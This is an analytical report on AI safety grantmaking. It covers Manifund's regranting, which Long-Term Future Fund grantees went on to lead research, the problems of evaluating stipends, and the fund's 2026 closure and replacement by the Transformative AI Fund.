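Richardson had doubts about three larger regrants, all to organisations.

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantor | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a benchmark | $200,000 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Plans were confidential, and the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI |
| Center for AI Safety, for a publishing platform | $250,000 | Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks ran the organisation |
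| SaferAI, for general support | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Its leaders were inexperienced for how fast it was growing |

Gleave defended his grant to SaferAI, saying it was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union and couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks objected that the platform, AI Frontiers, had launched only two weeks earlier, and that an older grant of his would have been a fairer example. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, added that none of the three was necessarily a bad grant. He complained that regranting had contributed little, because the recipients were already well known and donors could have given to them directly.

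The three grants Richardson criticised came to $550,000, nearly three times the $189,200 that regrantors had given to Richardson's three favourites. Richardson questioned whether the grants suited the programme but wrote almost nothing about their results. Regrantors had funded many individuals, but none of the six cases is an individual researcher whose stipend produced no useful work.

Another of the favourites had mixed results. Gavin Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors towards an updated survey of AI safety research. The survey came out as promised but got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and Leech never produced a planned version for policymakers. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less convinced than Richardson that the grant was especially good. Manifund claimed in its 2026 appeal to self-funded regrantors that the publicity led Coefficient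 Giving to "fund the rest". But according to Richardson, Coefficient Giving gave $5,000 and declined to pay for the policy version, while other donors gave $12,000.

Delegated budgets didn't end donor chicken either. Chen recalled that regrantors all thought Timaeus was obviously good but were unsure whose budget should pay for it. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, one regrantor recommends occasional small grants to signal interest, partly to break this kind of deadlock. The regrantor favours projects that others might overlook because they are small, politically awkward or run by people who don't realise they could ask for money. Obvious candidates, such as olympiad medallists changing career, are a lower priority because other funders will probably support them.

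### Regranting in 2026

By June 2026 Manifund had made 331 regrants worth $5.1 million, according to its *Where regrantors give*. The 2025 programme, which ran until that month, accounts for 146 of them and about $2 million. The median was about $6,500, a fifth of the Long-Term Future Fund's median alignment stipend. Many of these small grants paid for travel or computing, or topped up another regrantor's contribution.

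Four organisations (Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone and Apart Research) received $765,000, or 38 per cent of the money. Only a few regrants resembled the stipends that independent researchers live on, such as $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, and $40,000 for one project on world-models. Manifund had told regrantors in 2025 that it was more excited about grants to Hubinger's own MATS trainees than about a grant to MATS itself, because it thought the trainees had less money and visibility. Much of the budget still went to organisations.

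In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund sought $2 million to $5 million for its next programme. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start and another 20 people $50,000 each. Its main argument for part-time grantmakers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most people know of a few good projects that a foundation has missed. If many of the Future Fund's regrantors had no such project in mind, that would explain why so few of them were very active.

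Manifund published a list of six successes, reasoning that in hits-based giving a few can prove a programme's value. That holds only if the programme deserves most of the credit for them. One of the six is a $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom in July 2023, which Manifund says enabled six months of research. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Bloom $50,000 that February, and a $52,000 grant from Lightspeed was probably for him too. Because three funders supported him within about a year, his later success isn't good evidence for any one of their methods.

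Manifund also wants more regrantors to spend their own money. It says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and in 2026 it began asking such people to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. They know the research well and may be more careful with their own money. But if they become a main source of stipends, independent researchers will again depend on employees of the companies that some of those researchers want to criticise.

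## Which grantees went on to lead research

A research lead sets a research direction and supervises other people's work on it. The Long-Term Future Fund never published a count of the grantees who became research leads. Its payout reports name most recipients, so outsiders can follow some people from one grant to the next, but this method misses many of those who found a job.

### The April 2019 group

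A whole round is a better starting point than a list of famous names, because nobody chose its members for how they turned out. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave six individuals a total of $160,000 for AI safety research or study. Four received $30,000 each for alignment research. One received $30,000 for research on AI forecasting and strategy, and one received $10,000 to study before a PhD. (The group excludes Robert Miles's videos, an academic's research assistant and several grants with looser links to AI.)

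| What the fund's later reports show | People |
|---|---|
| Led a research team by 2023 | 1 |
| Received more research grants, with no mention of leading others | 1 |
| No later grant under their own name | 4 |

Alex Turner led the team. The four people in the last row don't appear by name in the fund's lists for November 2019, spring 2021, January 2022 to March 2023 or May 2023 to March 2024. They may have taken research jobs, moved to other work or received money anonymously. Nuño Sempere's evaluation had already shown that a lack of visible results needn't mean failure.

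At least one of the six therefore led research within four years. Even if none of the other five ever did, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent, because the group is so small.

The forecasting researcher's funding departed from its original purpose. Oliver Habryka wanted the first grant to give this person time to look for work after leaving a research organisation, and thought them "in a good place to find a valuable role". He planned to examine their work much more closely if they asked for money to do solo research six months later. They did ask, and Habryka reported a $40,000 grant that November, after good references and some promising drafts. A third grant, for $80,401, followed in spring 2021, bringing the researcher's total from the fund to about $150,000, compared with $90,000 for Turner.

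Daniel Eth, who handled the third application, liked the research, which compared bird brains with primate brains and biological evolution with deep learning. He was less sure that working independently was the best arrangement. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that he thought long-term independent researchers risked drifting away from the field's real concerns, getting too little feedback and failing to reach readers. He saw no sign of drift in this case, but thought the work had received less attention than it deserved. This case suggests that a person can do respected research for two years and still not be known well enough to attract collaborators or an employer.

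The reasons for the original grants also differed in quality. Alex Zhu recommended three of the four alignment researchers and gave nearly the same reasons each time, that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot from talking to them. He had co-founded a company with one of the three. Turner had already published a method, recently worked with DeepMind's safety team and received endorsements from several researchers outside the fund. Turner's record fits Sempere's impression that people with relevant experience did better, but it is a single case.

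### Alex Turner

Turner was a third-year computer science PhD student who supported himself by teaching. He asked for one or more terms of funding so he could spend the time on alignment. His method for limiting side effects was meant to ensure that a system told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought this line of work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems. He recommended it because of the way Turner worked, and wrote that he wouldn't have recommended so large a grant without other researchers' endorsements. By September 2020 he was still sceptical but more open to the approach. He also argued that a promising idea many people doubt is generally better to fund than one everybody accepts, because others are less likely to pursue it.

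| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $30,000 | Limiting side effects and making AI systems accept correction |
| September 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs would seek power |
| Spring 2021 | $30,000 | Completing the mathematics of side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group |
| March 2023 | $115,411 | Team of five, led by Turner, on steering models |
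| April 2023 | $220,000 | A year's stipend (approved, but not yet paid when the fund reported it) |

Turner went from a first grant to leading a funded team in about four years. He may have been directing others somewhat earlier. In October 2022 the fund gave David Udell $100,000 for a year's research with Team Shard, a group studying shard theory. Turner was also working on this theory, which is an account of how training shapes an AI system's values.

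In 2023, Bergal and colleagues listed Turner's earlier grants from 2020 onward, leaving out the first one. If the fund could overlook its first grant to one of its best-known grantees, an outsider tracing less prominent ones will miss much more.

Turner already had a PhD place and some income, so the early grants probably didn't decide whether he became a researcher. They gave him time, and may have had more effect on what he worked on, since a doctoral student with less free time for alignment could easily have drifted towards a supervisor's subject.

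### John Wentworth

Wentworth's first grant was $30,000 in November 2019, for a theory of how agents form simplified pictures of a world they are part of. He had just attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was also posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had responded in detail. Habryka gave this as one of the main reasons for the grant.

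The better-known grant, of $35,000, followed in spring 2021. Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will settle on many of the same high-level concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is structured. If that is true, an AI system might learn human concepts without special effort, which would make alignment much easier.

Evan Hubinger, the manager who wrote up the grant, found Wentworth's project very exciting but didn't expect the results to change his mind much about whether AI systems would be aligned by default. He would have supported Wentworth even if the project had interested him less, because he thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure" to pursue ideas that excited them even if nobody else was convinced. Two researchers at MIRI also thought highly of Wentworth's work.

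Later that year Hubinger recommended a $50,000 grant for six months of general research, and a private donor paid it. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 in the same period for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka knew little about Eziz but was keen for more people to work with Wentworth. By the time the fund supported MATS in June 2022, Wentworth was one of the programme's seven mentors.

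So he had begun guiding others about two years after his first grant, without a university post or an organisation of his own. The fund then gave him $180,000 in September 2022 for a year's research and $200,000 in January 2024 for another year. Including the private donor's money, the five grants came to $495,000, enough for about thirteen typical six-month stipends.

The evidence that this money was well spent is mostly other alignment researchers' high opinion of Wentworth. Their opinion counts for something, since few others could judge the theory. But the first grant was for a theory with "a tight feedback loop" to real systems, and Zhang and colleagues record that the 2024 grant was still meant to bridge the gap between theory and practice. Wentworth became influential before anyone could say whether the theory would help align an AI system.

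### Marius Hobbhahn

Hobbhahn received $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his PhD in Tübingen, or about $3,300 a month. That is roughly half the median rate for the fund's later alignment stipends. Bergal and colleagues date the grant to February 2022, but *Marius Hobbhahn*, a page the same managers wrote for their sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, dates it to July.

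He had already published AI safety research on the Alignment Forum and held a place in a highly selective German scholarship programme. In May 2022, within months of his first stipend, the fund gave him another $50,000, this time to test a programme that would approach promising people and encourage them to move into AI safety sooner.

Hobbhahn wrote several papers with senior researchers and later founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. By 2023 it was working with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. In his 2025 profile as a Manifund regrantor, Hobbhahn says he is Apollo's chief executive and that its main concerns include scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

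The fund doesn't appear to have published what it expected from the first grant. The payout list gives its purpose as "Research on AI safety", and the longer account of Hobbhahn's strengths appeared only after Apollo existed. His good record may well have persuaded the managers in 2022, but readers can't tell from the later account whether they expected him to found an organisation or just hoped for a few papers.

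Hobbhahn now funds people who are at the career stage he was once in. He offers $1,000 to $20,000 for small independent projects, such as $3,000 for a master's student to build model evaluations for ten hours a week over three months. That is about $23 an hour, less than the $36 an hour implied by the Long-Term Future Fund's median stipend.

### Jeffrey Ladish

Ladish's $98,000 grant in July 2023 was mainly for starting Palisade Research, an organisation that would show policymakers and the public what dangerous things AI systems could do. It covered six months of his stipend and the organisation's first running costs. He had worked on information security at several organisations, including Anthropic, and was well connected in think tanks and AI companies.

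Caleb Parikh, who assessed the application, hoped that such demonstrations would increase political support for slowing AI down. He was most enthusiastic about those involving cyberattacks. Parikh was usually wary of people who entered policy work without first holding a job where mistakes mattered less, but Ladish reassured him by taking the risks seriously and making plans with experienced policy professionals.

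The grant had unusually specific aims. Palisade was to produce two or three demonstrations in time for an AI bill that Senator Chuck Schumer was working on, apply for charitable status, and hire a part-time research assistant and an executive assistant. Zhang and colleagues list these aims but don't report whether Palisade met them.

Ladish led research from the first day because that was what the fund was paying for. His case shows that the fund would back an experienced person to start something, but it is little evidence of whether a stipend can turn a newcomer into a research lead.

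### What the four had in common

| Grantee | Position at first grant | First grant | Later grants through the fund | Time until leading others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Third-year PhD student | April 2019 | 5 | About 4 years |
| Wentworth | Independent, after a summer programme | November 2019 | 4 | About 2 years |
| Hobbhahn | PhD student | 2022 | 1 | About 1 year |
| Ladish | Experienced in information security | July 2023 | None by April 2024 | None |

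All four had a public body of work before their first grant, and none was using the money to find out whether they liked the subject. Joseph Bloom, whose $50,000 stipend began in February 2023, was nearer to a beginner, but he already had an interpretability result and had finished in the top three on a training course for alignment engineers. In June the fund paid Jay Bailey to join Bloom's project, so Bloom was leading someone else's work within about four months.

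Graduate training is a weaker pattern. Turner and Hobbhahn were doing PhDs, but the fund's write-ups don't mention a graduate degree for Wentworth or Ladish. Repeat grants don't distinguish the leaders from other researchers. The forecasting researcher had received three grants by 2021, and Hobbhahn founded an organisation after two.

None of the four write-ups names anyone who would supervise the funded work. The fund could record such an arrangement when it mattered to the decision, as it did when Adam Shimi received $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research. Adam Gleave noted that Hubinger was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and counted this in Shimi's favour, along with a finished PhD and a wish to join an organisation eventually.

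Future research leads may still need supervision. The two PhD students presumably had supervisors at their universities. The other two had already shown that they could choose a problem and get other people interested in it, which is much of what a beginner needs a supervisor for.

Gleave also doubted that funding PhD students often changed their careers. He thought that people already doing a PhD were very likely to stay in their field, and that most talented applicants could find other funding. When the fund had paid for someone's PhD, he expected it had usually just let them start sooner. By that reasoning, the fund probably made less difference to Turner and Hobbhahn than their later success suggests. It may have made more difference to Wentworth, who lived on grants for years.

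Gleave made one of the few predictions specific enough to check. In spring 2021 he renewed support for an anonymous PhD student whose research so far had little bearing on long-term risks. He estimated a 25 per cent chance that the student wouldn't move to more relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. That period ended in 2024, but outsiders can't tell how the prediction turned out because the student is anonymous and the fund published no follow-up.

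### The grants that Bergal singled out

Asya Bergal, posting as abergal in August 2023, named seven public grantees that stood out as "great". Only one, Vanessa Kosoy, was an individual paid to do alignment research, and she wasn't a beginner.

| Grantee | What it was | Known grants |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Markets | Prediction-market website | $200,000 |
| AXRP | Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with alignment researchers | $5,280 and $23,544 |
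| Robert Miles | Videos about AI safety | $39,000 in 2019, and more later |
| Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament | Forecasting tournament on threats to humanity | – |
| David Krueger | New university alignment group | Up to $200,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical research on alignment | $100,000, twice |
| SERI MATS | Mentored training for new researchers | $316,000 |

Miles comes closest to being a beginner in research. In 2019 he said one of his aims was to become a technical AI safety researcher, but the fund was paying for his videos, and he succeeded at those.

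MATS is the only entry on the fund chair's list designed mainly for people starting out in alignment research. The list includes no grant that paid a beginner to work alone. The money for MATS would have covered a typical six-month stipend for about eight newcomers. When the fund made the grant, junior researchers had few places to try the work, and most of those depended on informal arrangements with a mentor. Parikh later wrote that the programme had substantially increased the number of mentored positions.

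Bergal included the list in a short section on the fund's achievements because readers of a draft had found the post too negative. The rest of the post was about the fund's problems. The list did not come from a review, and it left out private grants.

The list omits Turner, Wentworth, Hobbhahn and Ladish. Yet Habryka counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best, and in 2021 the fund wrote that Wentworth's research had "pushed the field of AI safety forward". Two experienced managers could therefore look back at the same record and choose different successes.

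### Why choosing successes afterwards misleads

Suppose a fund gives 100 people $40,000 each, and ten of them are leading research five years later. The fund has spent $4 million, or $400,000 for each research lead. But if eight of the ten would have become research leads anyway, the grants produced only two additional research leads, at $2 million each. Crediting the grants with all ten makes them look five times as effective as they were.

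Even if the grants had no effect, the fund could publish eight true stories of grantees who later led research. Each would include a strong early record, a grant and an impressive job. Readers would struggle to distinguish those eight stories from the ten the fund could publish if its grants worked.

This problem is worse for a funder that is good at spotting talent, for the same reason that a selective fellowship has successful alumni whatever it teaches them.

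Repeat grants can also make a single grant look more effective than it was. By 2023, when Turner led a team, he had received three more grants from the fund and a fellowship at an academic centre in addition to his $30,000 in 2019, so his success can't be credited to the 2019 grant alone. If every supporter claims full credit for the same researcher, the field appears to have gained several times as many researchers as it did.

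The AI Risk Mitigation Fund displayed Hobbhahn's stipend among past awards when it launched. A donor deciding whether to pay for the next hundred stipends would also need to know how the other ninety or so turned out.

### What the rejected applicants could show

The best available comparison is between grantees and people the fund nearly supported. Applicants who scored just above the funding bar are probably much like those who scored just below it, so a large difference between their later careers would be good evidence that the grants mattered. The fund had what it needed to make this comparison, since it kept average scores and, between May 2023 and March 2024 alone, turned down 513 applications that had passed screening.

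The funding bar rose at the end of 2022, and 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year would have failed the new one. A researcher could also compare the recipients of those grants with people who received the same scores a few months later and were refused. But the job market changed over the same period, so the second group may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the grants.

Too few people become research leads for either comparison to measure this outcome well. If 10 per cent of grantees and 8 per cent of rejected applicants went on to lead research, an evaluator would need about 3,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than the fund ever supported. A more common outcome, such as still working on alignment two years later, would be easier to study. If that were true of 60 per cent of grantees and 40 per cent of rejected applicants,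 about 95 people in each group would be enough.

Some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between them and the grantees. The comparison would still be useful for learning what this fund added, because an applicant who was refused and then paid by Manifund didn't need the first grant. But it would understate the value of stipends in general.

The evaluator could protect people's privacy by publishing only totals, but would still have to find everyone. If successful grantees are easier to trace than rejected applicants, the comparison will make the grants look more effective than they were. A short survey of both groups would help if people with no reason to please the fund were willing to answer it.

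Even a well-run comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding bar would reveal little about the best-known cases. Wentworth's 2021 application, for example, scored far above the bar, so no narrowly rejected applicant would be a fair comparison for him.

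## The Long-Term Future Fund's review of its own operation, and its closure

Following up with grantees and rejected applicants takes staff time, and by 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund didn't have enough even to answer applications promptly. Asya Bergal described the problem that August when she announced she would step down as chair. She and the chair of a sister fund had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and according to *EA Funds organisational update* they were stepping down as part of an effort to separate the two funders. Her criticisms were mostly about how the fund treated applicants, and she had no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined.

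### Rolling applications and part-time managers

When Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Managers with other jobs could set aside a few busy weeks for each round. After becoming chair in February 2021, she pushed to let people apply at any time, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She thought this had greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders had no way to support.

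It also gave every application its own deadline and required steady hours from people whose main job was elsewhere. The fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, but they worked less, and nobody formally managed them. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, and in the September 2023 question session Zhang attributed some of the fund's past failings to Bergal's uncertainty about which job did more good.

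Managers kept leaving, usually to concentrate on their other work. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan all became permanent managers and left within three years. Their replacements needed more help from Bergal, the fund's chair, who assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on most decisions. She estimated that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its manager had been at the fund. By that estimate, a manager with three months' experience needed about four times as much of her time per application as one with a year's. So when an experienced manager left, Bergal also had less time for everyone else.

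The collapse of FTX in November 2022 brought more applications and made each decision harder, because less money was available. It also left at least one manager with almost no time for the fund. This was probably Kagan, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. Kagan later gave the board work as the reason for leaving.

Managers had once debated grants with one another. By 2023, Bergal wrote, the "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine".

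### How long applicants waited

The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Its all-time mean was 54 days, though Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. The two numbers cover different periods, but the gap suggests that a few applicants waited far longer than the rest.

One such applicant commented under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 payout report. They had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. Someone from the fund apologised, said it had missed the emails, and sent an explanation.

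A researcher with no salary lives on savings while waiting for a decision. At the rate of the fund's median alignment stipend, a 29-day wait costs about $5,900 and a 54-day wait about $11,000. When EA Funds launched the fund's successor, it acknowledged that people who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Slow decisions therefore favour applicants with savings or a working partner, who aren't necessarily the best researchers.

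The 2023 funding shortage lengthened the waits, because applications on hold stayed undecided while the fund tried to place some of them with other funders. Zhang also admitted to putting fundraising ahead of answering applicants.

Participants in Zhang's question session argued about how bad the delays were. One pointed out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website, although the average was about two months and presumably included many easy decisions, and doubted that the fund could "get it together on a basic level". Zhang thought the criticism was very fair, but Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders, and because mostly part-time staff had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months. Someone with fundraising experience guessed that traditional funders take three to six months on average.

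Parikh's comparison is a reasonable defence of the fund's speed, but it doesn't excuse the eight-week promise. Applicants who expect to wait four months can keep a job or look for other money in the meantime, but those who expect to wait eight weeks may do neither. Parikh and Zhang accepted that the fund should set more accurate expectations. Bergal had already changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and to encourage those in a hurry to apply elsewhere as well.

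The fund already had automatic reminders, so better software would not have solved the problem. One manager suspected that people find it much easier to ignore a deadline once they have ignored the first.

### Why the fund published less

To save the managers' time, Bergal replaced the detailed public payout reports with a database of grants. She hoped managers would still write up grants on their own initiative, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement.

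The other change let grantees keep their grants out of the public record. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* was already offering this option in 2021. Bergal thought it had brought in better applications. In her view, both changes reduced what outsiders could learn from the fund but led to more good grants. She thought this tradeoff was worthwhile, but accepted that others might disagree.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, unreported grants made up 11 per cent of the money the fund recommended. The 52 recipients received an average of about $27,000 each, well below the mean for all grants in the period. The managers thought most people who asked for privacy didn't want strangers to connect them with effective altruism. Few asked because their research was dangerous to publicise. One manager was especially sympathetic to requests from people at the very start of their careers who weren't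 sure what they would do next. The unreported grants may therefore have gone to many of the beginners whose progress outsiders would most like to follow.

Another manager was less comfortable with the arrangement because almost all the grantees did belong to that community or closely related ones, and privacy only hid the connection.

The loss of detailed reports affected many more grants. For most grants from 2022, the public record has only a line about each grant's purpose, so anyone repeating Nuño Sempere's evaluation would have to guess what the managers had hoped it would achieve.

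### Kagan's criticism

Rebecca Kagan, commenting on Bergal's post, argued that the lack of time had also affected who got money. Kagan said managers had little training or support but a fair amount of power. They relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so people they already knew of were much more likely to get grants. According to Kagan, the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (a related community that grew up around LessWrong) but often missed promising people from elsewhere.

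A new organisation with a large budget or an unfamiliar plan takes especially long to assess. Kagan thought this had made the fund more likely to support individuals and to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an organisation. In 2020 Oliver Habryka had presented much the same fact as a strength. If Kagan was right, some independent researchers got grants partly because they were quick to assess.

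Kagan had seen the process from the inside, but gave no figures. People with connections in the field may also have more relevant experience, so a higher success rate among them wouldn't prove favouritism. Still, Kagan was concerned enough not to return to the fund. After FTX, Kagan was sceptical of any system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with relatively little supervision.

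### Why not hire less expert managers?

Kagan proposed a full-time chair, along with managers who had more time and less expertise. Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested this might work if applications near the funding bar are all worth about the same, because the fund would then lose little by choosing the wrong ones and wouldn't need experts to choose.

Bergal agreed in theory, but in her experience, managers she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject an application she thought really good, or missed something that made a grant pretty bad. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself, and her reading time was already the bottleneck for decisions.

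Parikh disputed Becker's premise. He said that quite a few grants that looked marginal to some managers looked harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. The fund had tried hiring people it was less excited about, and the results had discouraged him from hiring more people near the bar. They had also made him keener to create junior positions and to have more people available to manage the people in them.

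Becker then proposed training junior staff to rate each grant's risk of harm. They would approve low-risk grants on their own and send the rest to a senior colleague. This would suit ordinary research stipends, which carry little risk. Bergal had already conceded that another arrangement might be better overall, even if she would like the individual grants less.

Her experience also isn't a full test of Kagan's request for people with the time and help to learn the job, because the weaker managers were presumably part-time and poorly supported, like everyone else at the fund.

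Becker wondered why Manifund and the FTX Future Fund had found part-time grantmakers so easily. Bergal replied that regrantors can wait for a project that excites them, but the fund's managers had to work through whatever applications came in.

That autumn the fund advertised for a full-time chair, at $120,000 to $240,000 a year, in Zhang's *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023). The notice listed several questions on which the fund was still uncertain or divided, including how good independent research and upskilling were compared with established organisations and programmes. The fund had by then been paying for independent research and upskilling for more than four years. It was still recruiting in late November, and doesn't appear to have announced a permanent appointment.

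### The closure in August 2026

Parikh wrote the closing announcement, which is dated 11 August 2026 on the EA Forum. He stressed that the other managers might disagree with some of his reasons.

He and his colleagues had other work that they thought was more valuable than running the fund, such as Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. Other grantmakers had moved into the field. Parikh expected billions of dollars to come from employees of AI companies, but didn't think a lack of people to read applications was the main obstacle to spending the money well. He cared more about noticing important ideas that others had overlooked and acting on them quickly. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spend too little time on research or building organisations.

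His other reason was legal. EA Funds had agreed to join the Centre for Effective Altruism, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave a target date of 1 July 2025. Parikh wrote that many of the grants he found most exciting had also created the most legal risk for the centre. His examples included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Most of what the fund supported caused no difficulty, but he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

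Parikh didn't mention slow responses or a shortage of money among his reasons. The fund had about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023. Still, the closure looks like the culmination of a problem Bergal had described three years earlier, when managers were already leaving for work they valued more. Zhang said in 2023 that people had talked of replacing the fund since at least early 2022. Parikh didn't connect this history to the closure, so the link is an inference.

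The Long-Term Future Fund planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other long-term projects, and to give about $0.9 million to its successor. Much of the $2.8 million would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expected roughly $2 million from the fund. Almost all the applications that applicants had agreed to share went into that round automatically. Giving What We Can was still willing to pass some donations to the old fund until October, because the managers planned to allocate its final balance late in the year.

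Habryka was one of the fund's managers and also ran the platform that would distribute its money. Lightcone therefore waived its 5 per cent fee, worth about $100,000 on $2 million. One commenter replied that a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, some of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

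Parikh and Habryka both became evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and some managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh directs. Parikh also agreed to advise the new fund at EA Funds. If one of these funders turns a researcher down, Parikh may therefore also have a say in the next funder's decision.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day it closed the Long-Term Future Fund. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. At the launch, he was hiring a full-time colleague who would spend more than 80 per cent of their time on grants.

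Together they would provide the equivalent of perhaps 1.8 full-time grantmakers, or less if Lundin spends much of his time raising money. The old fund had about 1.5, so the new team may not have many more hours, but none of its members has to fit grantmaking around another job. EA Funds is relying on dedicated staff, while Parikh argues that the best judges are people who spend most of their time doing the work themselves.

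The new fund focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and also supports forecasting and field-building. It will consider a few projects on other questions, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. It won't pay for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved, so its scope is narrower than the old fund's.

Individuals can apply at any time, and Giving What We Can says the fund also supports training for researchers. Its typical grants start at $10,000, more than some of the old fund's smallest awards, such as Joshua Clymer's $1,500 and Iván Godoy's $6,000. EA Funds hasn't set a minimum, but its priority is helping new organisations get started, and a beginner who needs a few thousand dollars may find it harder to get a grant.

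EA Funds would not promise a response time until it was confident of meeting it, and warned that responses would be slower in the first few months. It also reversed part of Bergal's policy on publication. Grants are public by default, and private grants will still count in the fund's published totals.

Giving What We Can took the $0.9 million as a good sign, because the old managers could have awarded the money themselves. The managers' confidence is some evidence in the new fund's favor, though it isn't wholly independent because Parikh is an adviser. The sum would pay for about 21 grants of the old fund's average size, so the new fund will need other donors to support as many researchers as the old one did.
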